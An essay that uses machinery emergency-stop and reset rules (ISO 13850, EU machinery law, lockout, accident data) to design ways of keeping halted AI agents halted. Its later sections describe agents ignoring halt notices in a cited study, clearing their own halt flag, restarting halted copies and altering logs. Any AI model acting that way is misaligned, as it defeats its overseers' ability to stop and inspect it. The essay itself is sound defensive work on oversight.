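# Restarting a halted AI system: what the machinery rule that a reset must not restart offers

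## How a machine is stopped, reset and started again

An emergency stop halts a machine to avert or reduce a danger. A person triggers it with a single action, usually by pushing a red button. Suppose a worker stops a metal press and reaches between the tools to pull out a jammed part. A colleague on the far side thinks the job is over and resets the button by twisting it until it springs back. Under the machinery rules, the press must stay still until someone gives a separate command to start it.

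The colleague's twist of the stop button is weak evidence that the press is safe to run. People release a stop button because they think the trouble is past, but also to silence an alarm or to find out whether the button is why the press won't run. They may not have looked between the tools, and some of them don't want the press to run at all. If the release also started the press, releasing the button for any of these reasons could crush the worker's hands. With a separate start command, someone would have to make a second mistake, at a control meant for starting the press.

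Two mistakes in a row do happen, so the rule should not be the worker's main protection. The International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard, *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), includes a note that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. It is a backup to other safeguards. The newer of the European Union's two machinery laws, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires manufacturers who expect blockages to supply, where appropriate, the protective devices and tools for clearing them safely. Manufacturers must also fit isolators, which cut the machine off from its energy, and these must be lockable wherever reconnection could endanger someone.

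### The four states

A machine that follows the rule passes through four states, and a single event permits each step forward.

| State | What the machine does | What a start command does | Event that permits the next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running | Works | Nothing new | Someone presses the emergency stop |
| Stopped and latched | Comes to rest and stays there | Nothing | Someone resets the stop |
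| Reset and ready | Stays at rest | Starts the machine | Someone gives a start command |
| Running | Works again | Nothing new | Someone presses the emergency stop |

The latch is whatever keeps a stop in force until someone deliberately clears it. On a button it is a mechanical catch, and thanks to the catch the worker can let go of the button and walk round to the jam while the stop command continues. The reset is the deliberate act that clears the latch. It permits a start and sets nothing in motion. (Anyone who presses the button in the third state puts the machine back into the second.)

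ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the same standard, includes a timing diagram that shows the sequence on two levels, operation and non-operation. The labels begin a little before the stop, when a person becomes aware that an emergency stop is necessary, and continue with the initiation of the stop, the stop condition and the reset. The only remark about what follows the reset is that the machinery "can be restarted". The restart has no label of its own, which makes sense because the emergency stop ends with the reset and whatever comes after it is ordinary starting.

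Several details in the 1996 edition prevent the sequence from being bypassed. While the latch holds, no start command may take effect, whether it is "intended, unintended or unexpected". The control system must also discard any such command, because if it stored the command and carried it out at the moment of the reset, the reset would start the machine.

It must also be impossible to latch the button without producing a stop command, so nobody should find a button pushed in on a machine that is still running. If the device fails, producing the stop command takes priority over latching. If people have pressed several buttons, the machine must not restart until someone has reset all of them. Suppose the worker at the press had pushed the button on one side and somebody else had pushed the button on the other. The colleague's twist would then release one button but leave the other latched.

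ISO also required in 1996 that a reset be possible only by a manual action on the stop device itself. Whoever wants to release the stop therefore has to go to where someone pressed it, and may see why they did.

### The wording in the standard and in the law

Under the 2015 edition, once someone has activated the stop, "it shall be maintained until it is manually reset", and no start command may take effect on the operations that the stop has halted. The reset must be an "intentional human action" and "shall not initiate machine start up". ISO confirmed this third edition in December 2020 and has had it under periodical review since 15 October 2025. The review could lead to a new edition, but the third was still the published one in the spring of 2026.

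The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), commonly called the Machinery Directive, has the same rule in point 1.2.4.3 of Annex I, which contains the essential health and safety requirements for machines. The stop command must last until someone has "specifically overridden" the latched device, only "an appropriate operation" may release the device, and "disengaging the device must not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". The Regulation of 2023 keeps the rule in point 1.2.4.3 of Annex III, under which the release "shall not restart the machinery or related product" and only makes a restart possible. The new wording replaces "must" with "shall" and adds related products, such as lifting accessories and safety components, which the Regulation covers along with machines.

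As of October 2026, the Directive still applies. According to the consolidated text of 29 May 2026, the European Union will repeal it on 20 January 2027 and apply the Regulation from that day. Products that manufacturers placed on the market under the Directive before then may stay on sale, so machines built to the older text will be around for years. The EU amended the Regulation again in July 2026 through its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to AI rules, but kept the starting date, as Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy noted in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). Each member state must write a directive into its own law, whereas the new Regulation applies directly, as Murphy explains in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* (2026).

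The law sets the result a manufacturer must achieve. A standard such as ISO 13850 describes one technical way to achieve it, and following the standard is voluntary. Where the EU has formally recognised a standard, as it does for machinery in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023), authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

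The ISO and EU wordings differ in ways that hardly matter for a press but could matter a good deal elsewhere. ISO explicitly requires a human to perform the reset deliberately, while point 1.2.4.3 in the EU's laws requires only an "appropriate operation". On a factory floor, that operation is a twist, a pull or a turn of a key, which takes a hand. Where software holds the stop in force, a program could also perform the operation, and ISO's requirement that a human do it would rule that out. The EU's text also specifies, as ISO's clause on the reset does not, that the release does "permit restarting", so the release changes what is allowed while the machine stays still.

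Point 1.2.3 of the European Union's Directive separately covers the start command. It must be possible to start a machine only by "voluntary actuation of a control device provided for the purpose", and the same applies to restarting it after a stoppage, "whatever the cause". There are exceptions, mainly for machines in automatic mode. Together, the two points require two deliberate acts to get a machine running again after a latched stop.

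Stopping a machine is meant to be much easier than restarting it. One action is enough, the stop overrides every other function, and ISO requires a design that lets a person press the button without first considering the consequences. The Directive gives the stop control priority over the start controls. If a machine has more than one control position, using one must block the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. So people at several positions can ordinarily stop the machine at any moment, but only one position at a time can start it. This is presumably because a needless start can sever someone's hand, while a needless stop usually just loses some production.

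Each emergency stop device has a span of control, the standard's term for the part of the machine that the device stops and holds at rest. By default this is the whole machine. ISO allows narrower spans where stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards or affect production unnecessarily, provided that people can tell which button belongs to which section. The person who resets a button has to know which operations it had stopped, because a start command can then restart them.

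### Halted AI systems

The machinery laws cover some AI. The Regulation defines machinery essentially as an assembly of linked parts "at least one of which moves", so a robot qualifies whether or not its controls have learned from data. The European Union also requires special conformity procedures for machinery in which machine-learning systems with self-evolving behaviour ensure safety functions. Under the amendment of July 2026, the European Commission must add requirements from the EU's AI Act to Annex III for machinery with high-risk AI by 2 August 2028. The Department for the Economy says these include risk management, data governance and technical documentation, and mentions no change to the stop clause.

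Software that answers questions from a data centre has no moving parts in this sense, and the stop clause does not bind the company that runs it, although the AI Act has its own stop requirement for some systems. So the machine rule is an analogy for most of the AI systems that companies or governments have halted. It is easier to see how far the analogy applies after separating the several things that people commonly call "the AI".

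A model is a very large collection of numbers and a recipe for calculating with them, which together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. It does nothing while it is only stored on a disk. An AI service is a model that a company has loaded onto servers and opened to users, who send requests through an app or from their own software.

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps. At each step, the model's output names an action, such as searching a mailbox or running a piece of code. An ordinary program, which developers call a harness or scaffold, carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model as new input. The harness also keeps the record of the task and holds the credentials, meaning the passwords and access keys the agent needs to use other systems, so the model can't open a mailbox by itself.

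A training run is the process of producing or changing a model. Large numbers of processors adjust the model's numbers, often for weeks, using example data or practice tasks. At intervals they save a checkpoint, a stored state from which the run can continue later.

A company can halt a service by turning away requests while the servers keep running, or by shutting down the servers. It can halt an agent by ending the program that runs it, or by leaving the program running and withdrawing the agent's credentials. It can halt a training run by ending its jobs on the processors, which leaves the last checkpoint on disk. Whether the four states of the press survive depends on the method.

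Suppose that an engineer halts an agent by withdrawing its credentials but leaves the program running. The program tries to log in once a minute and fails each time. Two days later another engineer, who is putting the company's access rights in order, restores the credentials. The next attempt succeeds and the agent continues its task. Like the colleague at the press, the second engineer reset the stop for an innocent reason. The press stayed still, but the agent went straight from "stopped and latched" to "running" because restoring the credentials was both the reset and the start command.

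A training run can have the opposite gap, in which no latch keeps a stop in force. After an engineer has ended the run's jobs, the run continues only when something submits them again with a checkpoint to load. If a person does this deliberately, it is a valid start command. Without a latch, however, a colleague with access to the processors could submit the jobs a minute later, and so could a scheduling program that treats every ended job as a crashed one. The scheduler's resubmission would be an automatic restart, a return to operation without a new human command.

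With a service, the latch may lie outside the software. If a government has ordered a company to switch its service off, the order keeps the stop in force, even though the company's engineers could still switch the service back on. The reset would be a decision by the government or a court to lift the order, and the start command would be whatever the engineers then do to restart the service.

That last example also raises the question of who has the authority to reset a machine. Anyone who can reach the button on a press can physically reset it, and the clauses quoted above require a deliberate act without naming who should perform it. For an AI system, the engineer on duty, the company's management, the customer who uses the agent and the authority that ordered the halt might each claim the decision. The restart authority is the person or body whose decision the system needs before it may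 run again, and it need not be the person who types the command. A halted AI system has no button that someone twists to release, so the question is what its reset and its start command are, and who gives them.

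## Keeping a halted system halted

A latch has to hold even if the power fails and returns, or if somebody presses the wrong button. Machines manage this with a few simple parts. Much server software is designed to do the opposite and restart a stopped program as quickly as possible.

### How a machine stays stopped

The mechanical catch in an emergency stop button holds through a power cut. Many machines have a second safeguard in the circuit that controls the motor. The start button lets current through only while the operator presses it. That current turns a coil into a magnet, which pulls several contacts together. Some of the contacts feed the motor, and one carries current around the start button, so the coil stays powered after the operator lets go. When someone presses a stop button, the coil loses its current and springs pull the contacts apart. Releasing the stop button doesn't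 restart the motor, because the start button and the contact that bypasses it are both open.

A power cut has the same effect. But if the power fails on a cheap bench grinder with a plain on/off switch and nobody turns the switch off, the wheel spins up when the power returns, perhaps while someone is changing it. With a coil and contacts, the grinder would stay still until someone pressed start.

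Under point 1.2.6 in Annex I of the European Union's Directive, neither the loss of power nor its return may create a dangerous situation. The first specific requirement listed is that the machine must not start unexpectedly. The Regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, extends the point to communication networks, so a robot that has lost contact with its control server must not start moving unexpectedly when the connection returns.

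In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has similar rules for particular machines. Its woodworking standard requires that machines be prevented from restarting automatically after a power failure if a restart might injure the operator. On mechanical power presses, the motor starter must disconnect the motor when the power fails, and someone must press the start button to restart the motor once power returns.

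ISO has a separate standard on unexpected start-up, ISO 14118. It covers starts caused by stored energy, such as a compressed spring, and by outside influences, such as wind. The 2017 edition also has a clause on preventing people from operating a start control unintentionally.

Workers who repair a machine from the inside need more protection than a latched button gives. Karimi (2019), in a thesis on how Quebec companies control hazardous energy, describes the usual method, lockout. An authorised worker cuts the machine off from its energy sources and locks the isolator with a key that only they hold. They then release any stored energy and verify the isolation, for example by trying to start the machine.

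### What the accident reports show

In *Analysis and prevention of serious and fatal accidents related to moving parts of machinery*, Chinniah (2015) analysed 106 accident reports from manufacturing and processing in Quebec between 1990 and 2011. Seventy-five of the accidents were fatal and 31 caused serious injuries. According to Karimi's summary, 34.9% happened during maintenance, 31.1% while workers were dealing with disturbances such as jams, and only 19.8% during ordinary production.

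In 33 of the accidents the company had no lockout programme. In 21 more it had one but the workers hadn't used the procedures, and in another two the programme had no procedure for the machine. Lockout was therefore missing in some way in 56 accidents, just over half. Some of these may not have been unexpected starts, since the workers may have reached into machines that nobody had switched off.

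The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health investigated 185 deaths over 25 years in installation, maintenance, service and repair work. According to EHS Daily Advisor's *Special Topics in Safety Management*, failure to remove the energy completely was a factor in 142 of the deaths (77%). The closest cases to a stop without a latch are the 31 deaths (17%) in which a factor was that nobody had locked and tagged the controls after cutting the energy.

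A colleague can start a halted machine, or the machine can start by itself. *Mechanisms Analysis for Fatal Accident Types Caused by Multiple Processes*, a study of fatal accidents in South Korea, found that most deaths from being caught in machinery happened when people were doing two or more jobs in the same place at once. In some cases the machine moved abruptly during maintenance, and in others a second worker started it after a misunderstanding. Gauthier, Chinniah, Abdul-Nour and colleagues (2021), in *Practices and needs of machinery designers and manufacturers in safety of machinery*, cite studies that attribute between 8% and 20% of machinery accidents to control systems that failed or operated unintentionally. A Polish study that Chinniah summarises put the share well above that range, at 54 of 144 accidents, or 38%.

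It is harder to say how well lockout works. Chinniah also reports on a review of 592 US incidents that killed 624 people. Nobody had attempted lockout in 70% of cases, while human error during an attempt accounted for 5.2% and mechanical failure for 1.2%. The last two shares could be small because lockout prevents deaths when people do it properly, or just because workers seldom attempt it. The review can't show which, because it covers only fatal incidents and doesn't count the repairs that went well.

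### What happens when an operator kills an agent

In computing, a supervisor is a program that starts other programs and restarts them when they end. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, has supervisors at two levels. On each server, a program called the kubelet manages pods, which are packages of one or more running programs. Above the kubelets, a controller keeps the number of pods equal to the number set in the company's configuration.

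An operator who wants to halt an AI agent on such a system, and who doesn't know it well, might go through these steps:

1. The operator logs in to the server and kills the agent's process. The kubelet registers that the process has ended, but not that someone wanted it to end.
2. The default restart policy is "Always", so the kubelet starts the process again. If the operator keeps killing it, the kubelet waits longer each time, normally up to five minutes, but goes on trying.
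3. The new process loads the agent's saved state and credentials and continues the task.
4. The operator deletes the pod. The controller finds no pod where the configuration asks for one and creates a replacement, possibly on another server.
5. The operator switches off the server where the replacement is running. Some minutes later, the controller creates another replacement elsewhere.
6. The operator changes the number of pods in the configuration to zero, and the agent stays halted.

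The first five steps fail because Kubernetes stores the instruction to run but doesn't record the kill as an instruction to stop. A machine keeps the stop instruction instead, because the catch in the button holds it in place while the coil loses the start instruction as soon as the current fails.

The zero in the sixth step works somewhat like a latch, because Kubernetes stores it and it survives a reboot. But it is easy to undo by accident, since the company may keep its own copy of the configuration, in which the number is still one, and apply that copy with every release. Releasing even a spelling correction would then restart the agent.

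On a single Linux server, the supervisor is usually systemd. It restarts a program only if someone has configured it to, which is common for services that have to stay available. It can also act as a watchdog, which requires the program to send a signal at regular intervals. If the signals stop, systemd kills the program and, with the usual settings, starts a new copy. So an operator who freezes an agent to examine it could set off a restart.

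The work can also resume while the halted process stays stopped. Many companies put tasks in a queue shared by several copies of a program. The queue deletes a task only when a copy reports finishing it, so if the operator kills that copy first, the queue gives the task to another copy after a time limit. Similarly, a standby copy takes over when the main copy stops responding. A scheduler that starts an agent at two every night will start it again even if the operator halted it earlier that day.

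Tools made for AI agents can also restart interrupted work. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) describes an engine that records each step of an agent's work in a journal and uses the journal to continue after a crash. It "makes sure each invocation" (each execution of the agent) "runs to completion". In one of the company's examples, hundreds of agents are endlessly retrying a tool because another team has shut down a service it depends on. Operators can cancel or pause those executions. But a cancellation doesn't latch, so it doesn't prevent a new task from starting. Restate's sample code for a chat agent cancels the current task and immediately starts another, which suits a user who has sent a new message. An operator who wanted the agent to stay halted would also need a way to block new tasks.

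### The return of Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay had an unexpected start-up in March 2016, after the company had taken it offline. Microsoft had released Tay on Twitter on 23 March and withdrawn it within a day because users had got it to produce racist and other abusive posts. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate such attacks.

On 30 March Tay was posting again. One post was about smoking drugs in front of the police. Tay also repeatedly sent users the same message, that they were too fast and should take a rest. Microsoft took it offline again and said it had accidentally activated Tay on Twitter during testing.

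Microsoft's statement didn't explain how a test had reached the public account, so it isn't clear which safeguard was missing. Factories have accidents in similar circumstances. In a French study of 88 machinery accidents outside production, which Chinniah summarises, 14% happened during the adjustments and tests between maintenance and the return to operation. People have to start a repaired system to test it, so a latch that stopped them would get in the way of the repair. If Microsoft had withdrawn the program's access to the Twitter account until it decided to bring Tay back, its engineers could have run the test without publishing anything.

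### A latch for an AI system

A simple latch for software is a halt flag, a database entry that marks a service, agent or training run as halted. Anything that can start the system (a launcher) would check the flag first and not start the system while the flag is on.

The flag has to be stored where every process can reach it. Helix Agents is a kit of ready-made code for building agents. According to its *Interrupt and Resume*, version 6 kept the list of running agents in each process's own memory, so a request to interrupt an agent failed with the error "INTERRUPT_NOT_LOCAL" if it reached a process other than the one running the agent. Version 7 writes the request to shared storage, where the process running the agent finds it at the next checkpoint. If the agent hasn't responded after about ten seconds, the person asking gets a timeout error, but the request remains in force.

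This fixes the stop but does not add a latch. Helix Agents lists an interrupted agent as resumable, and the command to start a new run fails only if a run is already in progress. The user's next message could therefore start the agent again. That is fine for a pause button in a chat window, which is one of the function's intended uses. A halt flag would have to block both resuming and starting a new run, and apply to the whole agent, because a user can also open a new session.

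Getting every launcher to read the flag is probably the hardest part. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, built a check that Kubernetes runs before it creates a pod. The check was meant to warn AI agents off, but a halt flag could use the same mechanism. In strict mode, it blocked an ordinary account from creating a pod. However, it exempts system accounts, which Kubernetes' controllers use when they replace a pod. The check also doesn't run when the kubelet restarts a process in an existing pod, because that doesn't create a new pod. A latch with this design would probably stop a human engineer from restarting the system but allow both kinds of automatic restart.

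The check is safer in the harness, the program that carries out the agent's actions, because every launcher must start the harness to start the agent. A kubelet could then restart the process repeatedly, but each time the harness would read the flag and quit before the agent did anything. The harness should also read the flag before each step, in case someone turns it on just after a launcher has checked it. The Helix Agents framework, on one of the platforms it supports, already checks for an interrupt before each step and before starting any sub-agent.

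Showing the flag to the model and relying on it to stop would be a mistake. Munirathinam sent a halt notice to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in the middle of a server health check, and neither model stopped in any of 40 runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. These are old models, and newer ones may comply more often. But when the harness ended the run after detecting the notice, all 120 runs across six models stopped, compared with 23% when stopping was left to the model. The harness's success didn't depend on how the model interpreted the notice.

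The flag must survive a reboot, so it can't exist only in memory. It also shouldn't be part of the agent's saved state. Helix Agents lets users resume from an earlier checkpoint, and a checkpoint from before the halt would contain no flag.

A launcher that can't read the flag, because the database is down or the entry is garbled, should start nothing. The Regulation similarly requires that autonomous mobile machinery with a remote supervisory function must not be able to operate when that function is not active. The drawback for AI agents is that a database failure can keep all of them idle. Munirathinam says an agent should treat an unreadable signal as a refusal, but has the Kubernetes check let requests through if the check itself fails, so that the failure can't block the whole cluster of servers.

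A short grace period would reduce the problem for agents that are already working. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time", so a brief gap in the signal doesn't have to stop it. A harness could likewise let an agent continue for a minute or two without a successful reading. A grace period matters less for a launcher, because a system that hasn't started has no work to interrupt.

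The agent must not be able to clear the flag. Companies use agents to repair broken software, and one of these agents might find a halted copy of itself among the services that are down. If its credentials allow it to change the flag, it might "repair" that copy too. The permissions to clear the flag and to change the harness or its starting configuration should therefore belong to an account whose credentials the harness doesn't hold. The harness needs this protection because a version without the check would ignore the flag. The Regulation similarly requires the control systems of machines that learn to prevent the machine from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. Machines must also collect evidence of any intervention in their software, legitimate or not, and a log of every change to the flag would do the same for an agent.

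Finally, someone should test the latch by trying to start the system, as workers do after fitting their locks. For an AI agent, this means trying each launcher by killing the process, rebooting a server and putting a harmless task in the queue. Sawmill workers in a study that Karimi cites skipped verification, and some didn't read the instructions when they had only one or two energy sources to isolate. An operator who has set a single flag may likewise assume that nothing else needs checking.

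### Crashes and commanded halts

One objection is that automatic restarts keep services reliable. Servers lose power and programs run out of memory at all hours, and if each had to wait for an engineer to restart it, a fault that now lasts seconds could last until morning. Agents can also lose work. Restate gives the example of a research agent that fails after three hours, and the agent's users would presumably want it to resume where it left off.

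The objection is right about crashes, and machinery law is largely consistent with it. Both EU texts allow a machine in automatic mode to restart without human intervention after a stoppage, provided that this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The emergency stop clause has no such exception. A supervisor that restarts a system after a commanded halt overrides somebody's decision to stop it, whereas nobody decided that a crashed program should stop.

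Common supervisors can already distinguish the two if the operator uses the supervisor's own stop command instead of killing the process. The supervisors differ in how long the stop lasts. In the table, Docker is another system for running packaged programs, and each of its two rows shows a different restart setting.

| Supervisor and setting | After a crash | After the operator's stop command | After a reboot following that command |
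| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| systemd, set to restart the program and to start it at boot | Starts again | Stays stopped | Starts again |
| Docker, "always" | Starts again | Stays stopped | Starts again |
| Docker, "unless-stopped" | Starts again | Stays stopped | Stays stopped |
| Kubernetes, with the number of pods set to zero as the stop command | Starts again | Stays stopped | Stays stopped |

Under the first two settings, a reboot for an unrelated security update would restart a halted agent. In systemd, the "mask" command prevents this by blocking the service from being started, by hand or at boot, until someone reverses the mask.

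Recording whether an agent was interrupted or crashed helps only if the recovery software uses that record. Helix Agents has separate statuses for an agent that somebody interrupted and one whose process died. But its sample code for crash recovery checks only whether the agent can resume, which is true of both. A company that ran this code after every reboot would resume the agents its operators had interrupted along with those that had crashed.

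An operator in a hurry may also kill the process without recording anything, and the supervisor will then treat the halt as a crash. A single halt command could both turn on the flag and kill the process. It would have to turn on the flag first, because otherwise the supervisor might restart the agent before the flag was on.

Engineers would probably soon bypass a latch that also caught ordinary crashes. Gauthier and colleagues interviewed 17 machinery manufacturers in Quebec, and most of them worried about customers bypassing safeguards. One reason they gave was that safeguards complicate set-up and maintenance. Engineers who had to clear a halt flag by hand after every memory error would soon write a script to do it, and the script would also clear flags their colleagues had set on purpose.

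## The reset: what must be checked before a restart is allowed

An engineer who clears every halt flag with a script resets the agents without inspecting any of them. Machinery standards try to prevent this by requiring an inspection before anyone releases the stop. For machines that stop automatically, the standards also set requirements for the reset button and for what the person pressing it can see. Most of these conditions have a sensible counterpart for AI agents, but an agent is harder to inspect than an industrial press and may be able to interfere with the inspection.

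### Going to the button that someone pressed

ISO requires people to reset a stop at the device itself. This is inconvenient in a large plant, which may have dozens of stop buttons and one control room. According to *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, a question-and-answer page by the safety controls manufacturer Pilz, the rule prohibits a reset from the control room, and nobody may release a button until the hazard is gone.

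Each pressed button needs its own reset because people may have pressed two buttons for different reasons. One worker may have seen a jam while another smelled burning, and clearing the jam would not fix whatever is burning.

A single halt flag loses this distinction. Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The finance team halts it over a duplicate payment, and an hour later the security team tries to halt it over a strange login. The flag is already on, so the second halt changes nothing. Once the finance team has sorted out the duplicate, it turns the flag off, and the agent is allowed to run again even though nobody has looked into the login. A better latch would be a list of halts, with launchers starting nothing until people have cleared every entry. A "resume all" button in an administrator's console would have the same fault as a reset in the control room.

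Walking to a machine's reset button takes the worker to where the trouble was, which is harder to imitate in software. The closest equivalent is probably to put the reset on the page that shows who ordered the halt, why, and what the agent was doing. But that page shows only what somebody arranged to record, whereas a worker at the press may notice a loose bolt that nobody was looking for.

### Finding the reason for the stop

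ISO has extended the inspection before reset to more cases with each edition of its standard. In 1996 it only recommended an inspection, for machines that people stop by pulling a wire, when the whole wire wasn't visible from the reset point. The 2006 edition required manufacturers to call for an inspection in the instructions for all pull-wire machines, whether or not the whole wire was visible. By 2015 the requirement covered all emergency stop devices. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a switch manufacturer's guide to the standard, quotes the clause, which requires the instructions to tell users to inspect the machine to find the reason for the stop before they release the device.

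The machine can't detect whether anyone has followed the instructions, and people in a hurry may guess instead. This happened at Alton Towers, an English amusement park, on 2 June 2015, after staff sent an empty test car round a rollercoaster called the Smiler. According to CMS's *Major theme park operator fined £5 million over ‘Smiler’ ride collision*, the car came to rest in a dip in the track where the supervising staff couldn't see it. The control system then stopped the ride. The engineers thought the system was faulty and overrode it, and a train with 16 passengers ran into the empty car. They had had some time to look, because the safety system held the train for almost eight minutes, as Attractions Management reported.

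The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, found no fault in the control system, according to WiredGov's *Alton Towers’ owners fined £5million over Smiler crash*. The stop had therefore been correct, and the engineers' explanation of it was wrong. The regulator also thought the engineers had felt pressure to reopen the ride. Management had set downtime targets and tied bonuses to them, according to The Week's *Alton Towers owner fined 'record' £5m over Smiler crash*. In his sentencing remarks in *Regina (HSE) v Merlin Attractions Operations Limited*, Chambers (2016) blamed the company and described the engineers as "doing their best within a flawed system". The company later made a lead engineer responsible for decisions about faults.

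Calling a stop a false alarm is a claim about its cause, and it needs evidence. If a monitor halts the invoice agent for paying the same bill twice, a person who calls this a false alarm should be able to show that there were two separate bills. People find it harder to keep checking when a monitor raises many false alarms, because assuming another one is usually right.

### When the stop silences the alarm

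Another standard, ISO 13849-1, covers the safety-related parts of control systems, including stops that a safeguard triggers automatically. One such safeguard is a light curtain, a row of light beams across the entrance to a robot's work area. The robot stops when someone breaks a beam. Once the person has stepped through, the beams are clear again. If clear beams were enough to cancel the stop, the robot could start with the person inside. The standard therefore requires a manual reset where the risk assessment calls for one.

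*Manuelle Rückstelleinrichtung der Rückstellfunktion nach DIN EN ISO 13849-1* (2015), an information sheet from DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the conditions for a manual reset in the edition of the standard then in force. The reset must have a separate device that a person operates by hand. It must be a deliberate act, and it may succeed only if all safety functions and safeguards are working. Like the release of an emergency stop, it must not cause any motion by itself and only permits a separate start command.

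A monitor on an AI agent has the same weakness as the light curtain. Suppose the monitor halts the invoice agent for making too many payments per minute. The halt itself brings the rate to zero, so the reading returns to normal. If a normal reading cleared the latch, the agent could restart with the same fault.

Software is well suited to checking the condition about working safeguards. Before accepting a reset, the program that controls the latch could test whether the monitor is running, the log is recording and the limits on the agent's permissions are in place. An engineer who had switched off the monitor to examine the agent would have to switch it back on before resetting the latch.

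### Taped buttons and forgotten keys

Under the edition of ISO 13849-1 that DGUV discussed in 2015, a reset counts only when the person lets go of the button, so a button that is taped down or jammed can't reset anything. If the control system only checked whether the button was down, someone could tape it down to avoid walking to it, and every later stop would end almost as soon as it began.

DGUV compared what various faults would do if the control system counted the release and if it counted the press.

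| Fault | Reset counts on release | Reset counts on press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The button jams while someone is pressing it | No reset | One reset, and the system can detect the fault at the next stop |
| A jammed button works loose while the machine awaits a reset | False reset | No reset |
| A short circuit makes the button seem pressed while the machine awaits a reset | No reset | False reset |
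| A brief electrical disturbance looks like a press and release | Possible false reset | Possible false reset |

A reset that takes effect when the button is pressed protects against a taped-down button only if the control system checks, when the stop occurs, that the button is up. DGUV concluded that resetting on the press and resetting on the release can both be safe, provided that the control system looks for a change in the signal and for faults. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the newer edition of the standard requires a monitored change of signal, which can come from either pressing or releasing the button.

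A standing approval is the software version of a taped-down reset button. If someone sets "restart approved" to "yes" after one incident and forgets to change it back, a launcher that reads only this setting will treat the next halt as already reviewed. Each approval should therefore name one entry in the list of halts, be newer than that entry and work only once. A script could still issue a new approval for every halt, so approval should also require something a script can't supply unattended, such as a touch on a physical security key.

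ISO's 2015 edition advises against emergency stop buttons that people can release only with a key, but the reason is physical. IDEC explains that if someone leaves the key in the button, the next person to hit it in an emergency can injure their hand on the key. ISO still allows these buttons, but the manufacturer must explain how to use the key and warn people to insert it only for the release. Factories had used keys to prevent unauthorised resets, and IDEC suggests that workers fit personal padlocks instead.

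An agent's reset can require a credential, since a password poses no risk of hand injury. The principle that protecting the reset must not hinder the stop does carry over from machinery. If a company puts the halt command and the reset behind the same administrator's login, a night-shift employee without that login can't halt the agent either.

### The danger zone of an agent

Under ISO 13849-1, the reset button must be outside the danger zone, in a safe place with a good view for checking that nobody is inside. Where part of the zone is out of sight, the standard requires a special procedure. One solution uses two buttons. The operator enters the zone and presses the first, then leaves and presses the second within a limited time, because someone else could walk in after the operator has checked it. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* describes the first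 press as an acknowledgement that nobody is behind the equipment that blocks the view. It also suggests using badges instead of buttons, to confirm that the same operator completed both steps.

The danger zone of an agent is every account, file and outside service it can reach. For the invoice agent, this might mean a mailbox, the accounting system, a shared drive, the bank's payment service and the websites of forty suppliers. Nobody can see all of this from one place, because each system has its own records and often its own administrator, and some of the records belong to other companies. The effects can also be delayed, for example when a supplier hasn't yet read a wrong instruction the agent sent.

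DGUV notes that the 2023 edition restricts remote access to machines so that nobody endangers a person who is in the zone unnoticed. People who reset an agent almost always do so remotely. An equivalent of the two buttons would be to have the person in charge of each important system check it and sign, and to let the reset work only while all the signatures are recent. The signatures would have the same limit as the button inside the zone, which proves that someone went in but not that they looked behind the equipment.

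For the invoice agent, the people doing the checks would need answers to these questions:

1. What triggered the halt? The entry in the list should name the person or monitor and give the observation or measurement behind it.
2. What did the agent do last? The harness has a record of the actions it attempted. The bank and the mail server have records of the ones that took effect.
3. Which actions are unfinished? The agent may have sent a payment without receiving the confirmation, or changed a supplier's account number in one system but not in another. Someone has to complete or reverse each of these, or decide to leave it, because the agent might otherwise pay again after the restart.
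4. Which credentials does the agent still hold? Changing a password doesn't always end a session that is already open, and the agent may have received further credentials in the course of its work.
5. Are other copies running? A colleague may have started one for a test, and the agent may have started sub-agents. A copy with the same fault can continue the activity while the first agent is halted.
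6. Are the logs complete, and were they out of the agent's reach? One test is to compare them with the bank's records. A payment that appears at the bank but not in the log means that something is missing.

It makes sense to check the credentials and the copies first, because a copy that is still running can change the results of the other checks. Someone should also save the logs and the agent's state before any repairs, as AI law requires in some cases.

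Most of the questions on this long list have short answers for a chat agent that can only read a help page. Without credentials, for example, it has no payments to reverse. A reset takes more work when a company has given the agent more access, which is a reason to give it less.

### When the agent can reach the evidence

The analogy with machines is weakest here because an agent, unlike a press, may be able to clear its own halt and alter the records of what it did.

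The difference isn't quite absolute, because a fault can reset a machine without anyone pressing the button. DGUV warns that electrical interference on the cable can look like a press of the reset button. It calls for filters and suggests testing them with stronger interference than usual. Engineers can treat such faults as random because the interference doesn't depend on whether the machine has just stopped or what it was making. They can therefore estimate how often the faults occur and add protection until the remaining risk is small enough.

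An agent's interference may be connected with the halt. A model that has learned to get around obstacles to its task may try to get around the halt too. The agent could also destroy evidence without trying to get around anything, for instance if someone has asked it to free up disk space and the log is the largest old file. In either case, a year without interference would not be good evidence about the next year, because the agent may get a new task, a newer model or wider access.

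Protection should depend on what the agent can reach, not on how it has behaved so far. The account that clears the halt flag should already be separate from the agent's. The log needs the same separation, so the harness or an outside service should write it to storage where the agent can't change or delete entries. If the inspector finds that the agent could have edited the log, the log is no longer independent evidence, and the inspector must rely on records the agent couldn't have changed, such as the bank's.

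Engineers will also want to ask the agent why it did something. The answer can be a useful lead, but it may be plausible and still false, so somebody has to check it against the records. A second copy of the same model isn't an independent check, since it may have the same flaw. Asking the agent also means running the model again before the reset, so the inspector should run it without the agent's tools and credentials, so that it can produce text but can't act.

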